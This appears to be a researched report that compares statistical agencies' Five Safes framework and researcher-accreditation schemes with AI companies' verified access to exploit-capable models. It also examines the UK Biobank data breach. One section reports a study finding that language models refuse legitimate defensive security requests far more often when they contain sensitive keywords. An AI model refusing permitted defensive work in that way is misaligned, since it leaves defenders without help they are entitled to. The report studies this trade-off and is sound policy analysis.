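# The Five Safes and accredited-researcher schemes as a model for access to AI security tools

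## What are the Five Safes, and why compare data access with AI security access?

The Five Safes is a framework for deciding who may use confidential data, and on what terms. Statistical agencies use it when outside researchers want to study records that the agencies cannot publish. They consider the people, project, setting, data and outputs together. In 2026, AI companies faced a similar decision. Their strongest models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Security teams want to use this ability to fix their systems, and criminals want to use it to break in. Some companies now check who a security worker is before unlocking it. Statistical agencies have let vetted outsiders work with sensitive material for more than twenty years, so AI companies may be able to adopt some of their practices.

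### Microdata and re-identification

Statistical agencies mostly publish summary figures, such as unemployment by region or average income by age. Researchers often want the microdata, the records of individual people, households or firms, so that they can trace the long-term effects of a drug or find out whether a rehabilitation charity lowers reoffending. But as Desai, Ritchie and Welpton explain in *Five Safes*, national statistical institutes normally guarantee confidentiality explicitly when they run a survey, and patients and taxpayers expect it even when no one has promised it.

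Deleting names is not enough to keep that promise. Desai and colleagues mention a 109-year-old man living in Brussels. Suppose his row in a health survey omits his name and address but lists his age, sex, city, diagnoses and income. A local newspaper has probably covered his birthday. Anyone who matches the article to the row can attach his name to it and learn his diagnoses and income, which is called re-identification.

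One way statisticians measure the risk is k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of identifying details in it matches at least k records, so someone who knows those details about a person has at most a 1-in-k chance of picking the right record. For the man in Brussels, k is 1. The agency could hide him in a large group by changing his age to "85 or over" and his city to "Belgium", but a researcher studying extreme old age would then lose the details they needed. The number is also less certain than it looks, because someone had to decide which details count as identifying and how much an intruder already knows.

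Ritchie and Green's *Frameworks, principles and accreditation in modern data management* distinguishes two terms that people often use interchangeably. De-identified data have had names and similar direct identifiers removed, but an unsupervised user could still reasonably identify the people in them. Anonymised data carry no reasonable risk of this, even when anyone may use them in any way. Before the recoding, the Brussels row is only de-identified.

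### From four safes to five

At the start of 2003, the board of the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) received a proposal for a virtual research data centre, a secure research environment where academics could analyse microdata but not take it away. According to Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, the proposal came with a framework of four dimensions: safe projects, safe people, safe settings and safe output. It did not include "safe data". The framework described a single facility meant to give researchers detailed records, so there was little question about how much detail to release.

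By 2008 ONS had added the fifth dimension, data, because it wanted to describe everything it released in the same terms, including files that anyone could download. (Ritchie, in *The ‘Five Safes’*, puts the addition in 2007.) An American facility, the NORC Data Enclave, had already adopted the four-part version in 2005, which is why many US descriptions still leave data out. People first called the framework the "VML security model", after the ONS's Virtual Microdata Laboratory. The name "Five Safes" caught on only in the early 2010s, after a suggestion from New Zealand. That may be why the UK Data Service, which also runs a secure facility, dates the framework to the 2010s.

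*The Five Safes*, a page on the framework's own website, gives the current wording of the questions. Put plainly, a data holder asks:

- Safe projects: is this use of the data appropriate, lawful, ethical and sensible?
- Safe people: can we trust these users to handle the data properly? (This covers training and the likelihood that they will follow procedures, as well as good intentions.)
- Safe settings: does the place or system where they work prevent unauthorised use, and catch mistakes?
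- Safe data: could someone identify a person or firm from the records themselves?
- Safe outputs: could the published results give somebody away?

### Sliders, not switches

Ritchie uses "safe" as a measure, so a data holder can have more or less safety in each dimension. The word has caused trouble because some organisations in the early 2010s took it to mean that an arrangement had to pass on every dimension, and that a setting which was not "safe" must be unsafe. Desai and colleagues compare the framework to a graphic equaliser, the row of sliders on a stereo, because the overall sound matters and many positions of the sliders give a good one.

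Green and Ritchie show this by taking a single dataset and releasing it in three ways.

| Control on | Open file | Licensed download | Secure research environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | None | Some: online application | High: a person reviews the application |
| People | None | Some: licence | High: compulsory training |
| Settings | None | Some: online guidance | High: isolated system |
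| Outputs | None | None | High: staff review every result |
| Data | Very high: full anonymisation | High: little geographical detail, for example | Minimal: direct identifiers removed |

The open version, called a public use file, goes to everybody, including people who mean harm. The agency cannot know who the users are or what they want, so it has to build all the protection into the file before releasing it. With a licensed download, the agency has some trust in its users but expects a few to be careless, and blurs the data accordingly. In a secure research environment, the agency can leave the 109-year-old's exact age in place because it has trained the researcher, approved the project, prevented copying and arranged for someone to check the results before they leave. The data itself still gets minimal protection. UK LLC's *The Five Safes Framework* describes a British facility that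 removes names, dates of birth and free-text fields, and identifies no place smaller than an English region or a UK nation.

Ritchie's method for setting the sliders has two stages. In the first, the data holder judges each dimension alone and assumes that the others can be satisfied. For example, a committee deciding whether epidemiologists may use a dataset should assume that a suitable facility exists and judge only the purpose, because the ethics of the research do not depend on the computer it runs on. In the second stage, the committee considers the dimensions together. If no suitable facility exists, the arrangement as a whole fails, even though the purpose is good.

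It would be tempting to give every dimension a score and add up the scores, so that better training could buy a weaker computer system at some fixed rate. Green and Ritchie think this cannot work, and they give the reason in symbols. A trade-off of that kind assumes

safe use = f(people, setting)

with people and setting as separate quantities. What actually holds is closer to

safe use = f(people | setting, setting | people)

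where the bar means "given". The chance that a researcher slips up depends on the system she is using, and how well the system protects the data depends on whether she knows how to use it. There is no fixed rate of exchange, and nobody knows the values to put in anyway. (Desai and colleagues do call the dimensions "independent", which looks like a contradiction. They mean that people can discuss them one at a time. The risks are still tangled up with each other.)

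This leaves a lot to judgement, as the framework's own advocates admit. Green and Ritchie call it a framework for thinking that does not state a solution. They consider one UK government organisation's claim to be "Five Safes compliant" meaningless, because even a thoughtless plan can have an entry under all five headings. An AI company that adopts the framework therefore gets a set of questions and a habit of asking them together, but it still has to set its own thresholds.

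### Which controls to settle first

Ritchie sorts the five into two groups. Projects, people and settings are managerial controls, which are decisions about who gets access, for what purpose and where they work. Data and outputs are statistical controls, which apply to the numbers themselves. He advises settling the managerial controls first and treating the statistical ones as residuals, to be set afterwards.

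The argument rests on the drawbacks of each kind of control. Training courses and locked-down servers take money and patience, but they leave the data intact. Coarsening the data destroys detail the researcher needs and cannot recover. Desai and colleagues sum up the approach as "users first; statistics last". This reversed the practice of many agencies, which had started by asking how identifiable the records were. They report that one data owner turned down a paper called "Safe use, not safe data" on the grounds that data must always be safe.

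Even supporters of the Five Safes have not settled the order in which to consider them. In *'Five Safes' or 'One Plus Four Safes'?*, Ritchie and Tava put purpose first, because most of the worries raised in a long Australian consultation on data sharing were about who decides what counts as the public interest and how to stop a second, unapproved use. They group outputs with people and settings as practical arrangements, leaving only data as the residual. Green and Ritchie say that no dimension has inherent precedence. Sometimes the detail in a dataset is fixed before anyone plans access to it, and the other controls have to adapt. Felix Ritchie, an economist at the University of the West of England, wrote or co-wrote nearly all of these accounts, so their agreement on the main points is not independent confirmation. Still, the argument about lost usefulness doesn't depend on his authority.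 If removing detail from data or weakening a tool ruins it for good users, it makes sense to see first how much risk can be reduced by choosing the users.

### Models that can write exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the system's owner did not permit, and an exploit is the code or sequence of actions that makes use of it. Until recently, finding serious vulnerabilities and building exploits took rare skill. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. By late October, Anthropic's *Discovering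 and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) had described five complete attack chains built with an internal research model, including a one-click takeover in Chrome and a Linux attack that needed no click. An exploit-capable model is one that can find a flaw and turn it into a working exploit.

These are a company's claims about its own product, but people outside the company have also seen the change. In KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, dated a noticeable improvement to early 2026. Otto's *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (2026) recounts how a reporter who had never hunted for a vulnerability found a critical one in six hours in November, using two free AI models. The flaw was in a WordPress plugin that more than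 40,000 sites use.

Defenders and attackers need much the same help, which is known as the dual-use problem. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to scan a private codebase for common security flaws. The user may be testing their own company's product or starting a break-in, and the wording of the request would be the same. Even a working exploit has a legitimate use, since it proves to a sceptical software maker that a flaw is real. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that Google's threat researchers have already seen both state-linked and criminal groups adopt AI across their operations.

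A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, or add a safeguard classifier, an automated filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Either method will also turn away some legitimate users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Borges, Price and Levinson, 2026) used 2,390 real examples from a US student competition in which teams defend computer networks. It found that models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral words. Models refused even more often when users stated that they had authority to do the task. This is frustrating for defenders but partly reasonable, because an attacker can easily make the same claim. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark for this trade-off, therefore counts both help with misuse and refusal of legitimate defence as errors.

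### The same choice, with different people at risk

An AI company that blocks security work for everyone is like an agency that publishes only public use files. Neither knows who its users are, so the agency removes detail that researchers need and the company refuses requests from defenders. Companies also run trusted-access programmes, which verify security workers and give them a model with fewer blocks. Anthropic's has had three tiers since October, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). In Ritchie's terms, a company that does this relies on managerial controls so that it can relax controls on the product.

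The main difference is whom the controls protect. A data agency protects the people in its records. It promised them confidentiality, knows which rows are theirs, and fears that information about them will get out. Desai and colleagues can therefore use a single test, at least for the sake of argument, which is that no breach has occurred unless somebody identifies a person or a group. The agency can act on that test directly by recoding a row or withholding a table.

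A model provider has to protect third parties whom a user might attack, such as a hospital, a bank or the customers of a power company. Most of them have no dealings with the provider, which has no record of them and cannot list them in advance. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimates that for most of its partner organisations, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Unlike in data access, the harm comes from what the user does to a machine elsewhere. Running an exploit against a server is ordinary security work if the owner has agreed to the test, but running the same file against another server without permission is an attack. The provider cannot tell the two apart by examining the file, so it has nothing like k to calculate. It needs to know about target authorisation, the permission of the system's owner, which is a fact about the world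 outside the model.

An agency can also usually assume that nobody else is handing out the records it withholds, but a model provider can't assume this about its model's capabilities. Otto's two models were free, and in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Even careful user checks protect the hospital only from what the provider's model can do and freely available models can't.

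## How does a statistical agency accredit researchers, institutions and projects?

Suppose a labour economist at a British university wants to find out how the minimum wage affects young workers. The records she needs are in a dataset called Longitudinal Education Outcomes, which links people's education to their later jobs, benefits and earnings. British officials have already approved research on this subject, but she can't just download the data, because the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public authorities share such records for research only with accredited people, through accredited facilities, for accredited projects.

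People, organisations and uses each need separate approval. Approving a person means deciding that she is competent to handle the data and has promised to follow the rules. Approving an organisation means deciding that its premises, systems and staff are good enough, and this applies to both the facility that holds the data and the university that employs her. Approving a use means deciding that one particular study, with these variables and these named people, is lawful and worth doing. If ONS accredited the economist last year and she has been studying pensions, she still needs approval for a new study before she can open the education records.

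The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, is the accrediting body. It published its rules in the *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* (2018) and has set up a Research Accreditation Panel to apply them. ONS, the Authority's executive office, handles applications from researchers and runs the Secure Research Service, the secure research environment in this example. According to the Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*, the Act covers nearly everything that public authorities hold, except data from providing health services or adult social care. Researchers can use the same procedure to access ONS's own unpublished data under an older law, the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007.

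The Act uses "de-identified" in a stricter sense than Ritchie and Green do. The records must have no names and must not be reasonably likely to reveal who someone is. The facility has to de-identify them to this standard before the economist sees them.

### The researcher

The economist can first apply for her own accreditation, which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) grants in full or provisional form. For full accreditation, she needs a degree with a substantial proportion of mathematics or statistics, at lower second-class level or above, or, if her degree was in another subject, at least three years of quantitative research experience. She opens an account with an email address from her organisation, and ONS staff check her qualifications or experience.

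She then takes a free course called Safe Researcher Training and must pass a test at the end. The course covers data security, her personal responsibility, the Five Safes, and statistical disclosure control, the methods used to ensure that published results don't identify anyone. Finally, she accepts a declaration committing her to protect confidentiality, and her name goes on a public register. *Researcher approvals and training*, a guide for people applying to use Scottish data, puts the whole process at about three to five weeks.

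Provisional accreditation is for people who don't yet meet the standard for full accreditation. If the economist's research assistant has just finished a history degree, he can apply this way, provided that a fully accredited researcher at the same organisation, most obviously the economist, agrees to direct all his projects and to accept responsibility if he breaks his declaration. This is the closest the UK scheme comes to one person vouching for another. Provisional accreditation lasts three years, by which time he should have qualified for full accreditation.

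The conditions for researchers are mostly about competence. The UK Statistics Authority verifies applicants' identities and asks them to disclose anything that might count against them, but its published conditions for researchers include no criminal record check or security vetting. It is stricter with the staff who link and de-identify the records, who should hold security clearance appropriate to the data. This makes sense because those staff handle names and addresses, which researchers never do. The Authority therefore learns whether researchers know the rules but little about whether they would break them on purpose, and it leaves that risk largely to the facility.

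Even an academic who wants to see the data to review her paper before publication needs accreditation, and provisional accreditation isn't enough. A colleague who only wants to read results that ONS has already cleared can have a lesser role that gives no access to the data.

### The employer's part

The criteria don't require a university to recommend a fully qualified researcher, but its consent matters if she wants to work from her own desk. According to the Office for National Statistics' *Accessing the Secure Research Service*, a university that meets physical, technical and governance standards can sign an Assured Organisational Connectivity agreement. Its accredited staff can then connect from its offices and, if ONS approves this too, from home.

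Where she may actually sit depends on the data as well. The owner of each dataset gives it one of these levels:

| Level | Where researchers may use the data |
|---|---|
| 1 | An ONS safe room, or one of the secure rooms known as SafePods and SafePoint |
| 2 | As level 1, plus an approved office at the researcher's organisation |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the researcher's home |

A project takes the strictest level of any dataset in it. If the economist adds one level 1 dataset to a level 3 project, the whole team has to start booking rooms, whatever agreement their university has signed. The university's agreement can also restrict access. If every dataset is at level 3 but the university has only an office agreement, she has to work from the office. Nobody may connect from abroad in any circumstances.

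Universities set their own rules for carrying out the agreement. At St George's, University of London, the deputy principal for research is responsible for the contract with ONS, and the research office keeps a list of staff who may connect (*Assured Remote Access to the Office for National Statistics' Policy*, 2021). The University of York offers to approve the assurance form that each researcher must sign and to register secure rooms (*ONS research data access*). The University of Plymouth's *Security and Usage Policy for ONS Secure Room and Remote Access* allows only university-managed devices and, on campus, permits access only from an approved secure room, explicitly excluding the staff restaurant and coffee lounge.

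Getting the agreement signed can be the hardest part. *Getting AOC connected to the Office for National Statistics*, which Hutchinson, Corti and Thomas wrote while working for the Secure Research Service, says that a researcher who needs data nearly always starts the process. It can be quick and painless if the organisation takes it on, but otherwise the researcher can spend months looking for people who can give the assurances. Even so, the number of agreements is growing. *Data access across the UK*, a report from ADR UK, a partnership that supports research on government records, counts 20 more in 2024–25.

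The university mainly promises that the room, the laptop and the network are secure, and gives no general guarantee of the economist's honesty or the quality of her study. If the university never signs, she can still do the research, because safe rooms and SafePods are open to every accredited researcher with a project. The safe rooms are in Hampshire and South Wales and are open from nine to four on weekdays, so she may have to spend a lot on train fares.

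### The project

Every study needs its own approval, even when everyone on it already has accreditation. The economist can apply for this at the same time as for her own status. The application has to meet these criteria:

- The research complies with UK law.
- Its primary purpose is to serve the public interest.
- She sets out her aims openly and will publish the results.
- It meets ethical standards suited to personal information.
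- The data suit the question, and she asks for no more than she needs.
- She names everyone who will use the data, and all of them hold accreditation.

A project can pass the public interest test in several ways, such as by providing evidence for public policy, improving official statistics or checking earlier research. A minimum wage study passes easily. A retailer that wanted the same records to find out where young workers are paid least would probably fail, because the test is based on a project's primary purpose, and the retailer's is private profit.

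One team member becomes the project coordinator. The Office for National Statistics expects this person to make sure the team follows the access conditions, report staff changes before they happen, answer auditors, and get approval before the project's purpose or timetable changes. A request for additional outside data goes through the same kind of review as the original application. The team may use machine learning inside the facility, but may not bring trained models in or take them out.

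ONS staff first check that the application is complete and the study feasible, and the Centre for Applied Data Ethics assesses the ethics. The data owners then have full discretion over whether to agree, so a department can refuse a project that meets every criterion on the list. Finally, the application goes to the Authority for accreditation on the Panel's behalf. Any of the reviewers may send questions back during the process.

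The Panel used to treat every project the same way. Its chair, Paul Boyle, describes how this has changed in the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel*, a review of the Panel's first five years. The Panel's secretariat now uses an assessment tool to approve simple, low-risk projects itself. More complex projects, such as those that link datasets for the first time, go to a few Panel members with suitable expertise. The Authority's guidance specifies three, at least one of them independent.

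The Panel can also accredit a "programme of research", so a team does not have to file a new application for every hypothesis. Boyle concedes that the Panel needs to explain this option better and give it a proper process.

### Volumes and waiting times

By July 2026, the scheme had accredited more than 6,400 researchers, 12 secure environments and nearly 1,300 projects, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Consultation Regarding Proposed Changes to Research Accreditation Criteria* (2026). Boyle's 2025 review had already reported more than 1,300 projects, and counted over 240 accredited in 2025 up to the time of writing. A running total shouldn't fall, so at least one of the two totals is inexact, and the evidence supports only a figure of about 1,300.

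According to Boyle, the Panel took an average of 19 working days to review an application in 2021. By 2025, the overall average had fallen to 1.75 working days. The secretariat handled 55% of projects that year, in an average of 0.63 working days, and Panel members handled the other 45% in an average of 3.1.

But an applicant waits far longer than that. The Office for National Statistics publishes times for its own service, and these are the figures in working days for the year to 30 September 2026:

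| Stage | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Application to approval, leaving out time spent with the researchers | 35 | 33 |
| Application to approval, all time included | 56 | 50 |
| Approval to data being available, all time included | 33 | 17 |

The two all-inclusive means add up to 89 working days, or nearly 18 weeks, from sending in the form to opening the data. The medians are lower, but they can't be added in this way. A typical project spends much less time in the second stage than the mean, because a few very slow cases pull the mean up.

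The Panel's 1.75 days would be about 3% of the 56 days before approval. The comparison is rough, since the Panel's average covers all the environments and a slightly different period, but that can't explain such a wide gap. Most of the wait falls outside the Panel's review. Applications spend an average of 21 working days back with the researchers, and data owners can take several weeks or longer to agree. Making the Panel 17 days faster was a real improvement, but very little time is left to save at that stage. Boyle seems to recognise this, since the Panel is now asking the environments to report their own turnaround times.

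### The secure environment

The facility, known in law as a processor, must also be accredited. Preparing data, which means linking and de-identifying records, requires separate approval from storing data and giving researchers access. One organisation may do both, but the separation also lets one facility handle the identifiable records while another deals with the researchers.

An institution applying for accreditation must show that it is a "fit and proper person", which in practice means having the necessary skills, equipment, policies and legal record. It must be subject to UK law, meet government security standards and agree to audits. It must also publish its policies on secure environments, de-identification, data retention and destruction, major incidents and confidentiality breaches. The UK Statistics Authority assesses the facility against the controls in ISO 27001, an international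 standard for information security, and asks for evidence that the controls work.

According to the UK Statistics Authority's *DEA Data Capability Accreditation Guidance* (2023), a consistent public accreditation process reassures the departments that supply data and lets researchers choose a facility without guessing how good it is. Reassuring the departments probably matters more. Hutchinson and colleagues say that data owners who lost confidence in the protection would release no data to the service, which would then have nothing to offer.

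### Expiry, renewal and proposed changes

A researcher's full accreditation lasts five years. ONS sends a reminder 60 days before it ends. To renew it, the economist has her qualifications or experience checked again and retakes the test. A facility's accreditation lasts up to five years, with reassessments during that period.

The project can run for five years at most. If a journal's reviewers ask for more analysis after it has closed, ONS can reopen it with all the economist's files as she left them. Everyone involved must hold valid accreditation throughout, but one approval can end without cancelling the rest. If the economist loses her accreditation, for example, the project stays accredited and her accredited colleagues can carry on.

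In July 2026 the UK Statistics Authority published draft rules that would accept two years of applied research experience, instead of the three ONS still asks for, and degrees with training in research methods of any kind, including mixed methods. Facilities would have to detect people who use a virtual private network to hide that they are abroad, and to set themselves reasonable turnaround times. In exceptional cases researchers could delay publication or leave out details, with the reason recorded on a public register. The consultation page gives a closing date of 23 October 2026, but the Royal Statistical Society's *Upcoming policy consultations* gives 31 December 2027, so the deadline may have moved.

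### How other schemes divide the job

Other countries ask many of the same questions but put the weight in different places.

In the United States, the economist would probably work in a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, a secure laboratory that the Census Bureau runs with a host such as a university or a Federal Reserve Bank. She would apply through the Standard Application Process, a shared online system that Congress required in the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018. The agency that holds the data decides whether to approve her project. To be approved herself, she then undergoes a background check and swears an oath, which gives her Special Sworn Status.

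Title 13 of the US Code, the law that protects census records, provides for that status by allowing the Bureau to swear in temporary staff to help with its own work. A visiting economist therefore takes on the same duty of confidentiality as a Census employee, and it binds her for life. For the same reason, her project must bring some benefit to the Bureau's own programmes, whereas ONS doesn't require British projects to benefit its programmes. The host institution agrees to house and help fund the laboratory, but it does not become the guarantor of everyone who works there.

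Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, begins by accrediting the institution. Under Commission Regulation 557/2013, a university or institute applies to become a recognised research entity. It must show that research is part of its purpose, that it has a record of publishing good work, that its researchers reach their conclusions independently, and that it can keep data secure. An authorised representative then signs a confidentiality undertaking that covers all the entity's researchers who will use the data. For each study, the entity submits a proposal that names those researchers and includes a signed declaration from each of them. The national statistical authorities that supplied the data must also approve the proposal.

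The undertaking matters more in this scheme than the connectivity agreement does in the British one, because the entity holds some of the data on its own systems and so provides the safe setting itself. Eurostat supplies these data as "scientific-use files", with some of the identifying detail removed, and keeps its most detailed records in secure facilities.

Australia goes further. Under the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022, which set up the DATA Scheme, only government bodies and Australian universities can become accredited users, not individuals. An applicant must show that it has suitable policies for managing data, the skills to protect the data, and a qualified person in charge. For each project, the government body that holds the data signs a data sharing agreement with the university, and the National Data Commissioner registers it. The parties must apply the Act's data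 sharing principles, which are the Five Safes in statutory form. By signing, the university becomes directly responsible under the Act for keeping to the agreement and for the staff who use the data on its behalf.

Statistics Netherlands also authorises institutions first. The Statistics Netherlands Act lists kinds of institution that may have access, including universities and the government's planning agencies, and other research organisations can apply for authorisation. An authorised institution then requests access for a particular project and signs an agreement on the conditions. Each researcher signs a confidentiality statement and works in the agency's remote environment. The institution is responsible for its researchers and their use of the connection, but does not hold the microdata itself.

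| Scheme | Approval of the person | Approval of the user's institution | Approval of one use | Who carries responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Digital Economy Act | Yes: qualifications, test, declaration | Only for access from its offices or staff homes | Yes: Authority and data owner | Mainly the researcher; a supervisor for provisional researchers; the university for its rooms and devices |
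| US, Research Data Centers | Yes: background check and oath | None as guarantor; a host agrees to support the laboratory | Yes: agency that holds the data | Mainly the researcher, under the same law as agency staff |
| Eurostat | Named in the proposal, with a signed declaration | Yes: recognition and a confidentiality undertaking | Yes: Eurostat and national authorities | The institution for all its researchers, and each researcher who signs |
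| Australia, DATA Scheme | No separate accreditation; the agreement governs who may use the data | Yes: accreditation | Yes: registered agreement with the data holder | Mainly the institution |
| Statistics Netherlands | Signed confidentiality statement | Yes: authorisation | Yes: project agreement | The institution and the researcher |

All five schemes approve each use separately. They differ over whether the agency assesses the user directly or through her employer, which matters when she changes jobs. In Britain, the economist's full accreditation belongs to her, and a new employer affects only which locations she can work from. Her assistant has less freedom to move, because his supervisor must work for the same organisation as he does. Under the European, Australian and Dutch schemes, the economist's new employer must have its own approval before she can continue her work there.

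Approving institutions saves the agency work because one decision can cover hundreds of staff, whereas Britain has had to accredit its 6,400 researchers one by one. But the agency then has to trust each institution to choose its people well and supervise them.

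## How well do the Five Safes protect confidential data?

Organisations have used the Five Safes for more than twenty years, but there is little public evidence on how often the arrangements fail. Green and Ritchie review the framework's whole history without giving a count of breaches, and Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) don't give a count either in their critique, *Not fit for Purpose*.

A count of breaches would also be hard to interpret. An agency can only count the breaches it finds, and someone who copies records for private use has reason to hide it, so a low count could reflect either careful researchers or poor detection. People also disagree about what to count. Desai and colleagues' test counts only re-identification, whereas a lawyer would count any export that the contract forbids.

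The most detailed public account of a failure comes from UK Biobank, a British charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers. It says it follows the Five Safes, though it isn't a statistical agency. It has also tried both ways of giving access, letting researchers download copies for years and then moving most researchers to its own platform.

### Copies on researchers' computers

In June, UK Biobank (2026) published an investigation by its Oversight Committee, which explains how the charity had addressed each of the five headings since opening to researchers in 2012. The charity vetted researchers, approved their projects, removed identifying details from the data, required institutions by contract to keep the data secure, and reviewed publications. Two of these safeguards were weak. The "setting" was whatever computer the researcher's institution provided, and the review of "outputs"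 covered only finished papers, so nobody looked at the files behind them.

About 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data under this arrangement. Most of the known leaks from these copies were accidents. Scientific journals often require researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers uploaded the data along with the code to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. GeekWeek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne* reports that the Guardian newspaper found a file there containing hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 people, with each person's sex and month of birth. With one volunteer's consent, journalists found that person's record using only the month of birth and one major operation.

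UK Biobank sent GitHub about 80 legal requests to remove files in the second half of 2025. Hundreds of repositories were removed, but some of the material survived in other archives and copies.

The charity says it knows of no case in 14 years in which someone identified a volunteer without the volunteer's cooperation. This is only partly reassuring, because a person who identifies a neighbour in a leaked file is unlikely to report it. The journalists needed the volunteer's help to learn about the operation, but a relative or colleague might know about it already. The Committee found little hard evidence on the risk of re-identification. It asked for a study that takes account of the latest AI models, and named Anthropic's Mythos as an example.

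Downloaded copies are also very hard to get back. Around 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting their data after their contracts ended. UK Biobank has the right to audit them, but an audit can't find every copy left on old laptops.

### Exports from the platform

UK Biobank opened its Research Analysis Platform in 2021 and, from mid-2024, required new projects to use it, with few exceptions. It marked its own data files so that nobody could download them. Researchers could still download their results, which they needed for their papers, but no person or program checked whether a file of "results" contained volunteers' records.

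On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed to say that UK Biobank data were for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff went through more than 160 listings. Most offered either help with analysis or data that were already public, but three seemed to offer volunteers' records. Murray (2026) said in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* that at least one of these appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers.

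The Committee traced the three listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals:

- At the first hospital, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's login.
- At the second, a temporary employee, also unregistered, had got in through a registered researcher's account.
- The third case remains unexplained. A screenshot in the listing showed identifiers issued to one hospital's project, but the dataset that the hospital obtained from the seller had gone to a different project.

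UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone altered the records and then exported them from the platform. It relies heavily on the hospitals' own accounts, which it could not verify independently. It also believes that nobody bought the data.

The Committee found that outside hacking played no part in the breach, although SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* calls it an attack. The files went through without any review. UK Biobank had been planning an automated check, partly because it estimated that checking by hand would need more than 80 full-time staff.

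UK Biobank's failure to detect the export is as worrying as the export itself. An independent expert who advised the Committee concluded that the charity might never have known without the email, because its own monitoring had missed all the listings. Eleven days later, another anonymous researcher reported a company that seemed to be using UK Biobank data in its training courses.

Moving the data to a platform did not prevent theft, but it improved the response. UK Biobank could shut out every user on 23 April, and it has begun searching access logs that go back to mid-2024, though they may be incomplete. It can't do either with copies on other people's computers. The platform may also have limited what people took. UK Biobank describes the exported data as tables, and it had never allowed anyone to download whole genome sequences. This is weak evidence that the download ban worked, because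 the sequences are so large that few people would have tried to take them anyway.

By December, the platform was reopening in stages, according to the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026). SC Media lists manual checks on files before they leave, two-factor login and automatic logout after 15 minutes among the new measures. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) adds that UK Biobank will vet researchers and institutions more closely and look more actively for violations. The file checks matter most, because people had used the lack of them to take data out. Two-factor login would stop someone with a stolen password, but a researcher who lends a colleague the password can lend the code as well.

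UK Biobank's platform was probably more permissive than most. HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* counts about 100 such environments in Britain and says that most limit what researchers can take out. No standard is compulsory, so each institution decides for itself. ONS reviews every result before it leaves. UK Biobank's experience therefore shows what can happen when a facility skips that review, but not how often a facility like the ONS one fails.

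### Researchers as people who make mistakes

Statisticians have traditionally tested a dataset by imagining an intruder who wants to identify someone in it. Ritchie thinks this is the wrong starting point for a facility whose users have all had training and approval. These users want to publish papers and keep their access, and are much more likely to misunderstand a rule or take a shortcut than to look up a neighbour's tax return. This view leads to "active researcher management", in which staff explain the reasons for the rules, get to know the researchers, correct small mistakes early, and design procedures that busy people will follow.

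Green and Ritchie give an example of how this changes the choice of controls. In 2011, Bleninger and colleagues pointed out risks in the results that researchers get from remote systems, and suggested restricting those results. Ritchie replied that the researchers were the real source of the risk, so training and managing them might work better. His approach would avoid restricting honest researchers' statistics, but it would require trusting them more.

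The evidence for active management is limited. Green and Ritchie cite a 2017 study they wrote with others as showing that the way a facility introduces its rules affects how researchers respond. This is evidence about behaviour in general. Showing that active management prevents breaches would require comparing breaches at facilities that do and don't use it, and Green and Ritchie report no such comparison.

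The leaks of UK Biobank data on GitHub fit Ritchie's picture well, because researchers who were trying to follow one good rule, publishing their code, broke another by accident. However, the Committee evidently didn't want to rely on better training alone. Its main remedy was to take the data off researchers' computers, so that they would have nothing to upload by mistake.

The marketplace listings don't fit Ritchie's account, since people altered records to sell them. Green and Ritchie say nobody can know how likely an authorised user is to sell sensitive information. But both tip-offs came from researchers, who are the people best placed to notice a thief and may be less willing to help a facility that treats them as suspects. Ritchie's approach could therefore help against deliberate misuse too, by making honest researchers more willing to report it.

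### The critique of 2020

Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts wrote their critique while Australia was drafting the law behind its DATA Scheme. Green and Ritchie answer them by name only on the meaning of "safe". The best replies to the critique's other points come from arguments the framework's supporters have made elsewhere and from how agencies use the framework.

Culnane and colleagues object that nothing is ever simply safe. An agency could make its data perfectly safe by deleting them, but that would defeat the purpose. Green and Ritchie call this a straw man, because they have always treated each "safe" as a scale. This is a little unfair, since the critics also say that safety is a matter of degree. They object that the scale has no defined levels, and that "safe" makes people more comfortable than "low risk" would. They prefer how cryptographers describe an encryption key, by stating how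 long it should resist attack and from what kind of attacker. Ritchie is right about what the framework means, but its name is misleading, as the critics argue. The government body that declared itself "Five Safes compliant" made the mistake they warn about.

They also complain that the framework sets no minimum standard and does not favour strong technical protection, so an organisation can declare its data safe even when anyone could re-identify the people in them. The critics would like more use of differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise to published statistics so that the results hardly change whether or not any one person is in the data. Green and Ritchie reply that even a precise measure of risk depends on guesses about the attacker, and they cite Bailie's view that an agency should consider its other controls when deciding how much noise to add.

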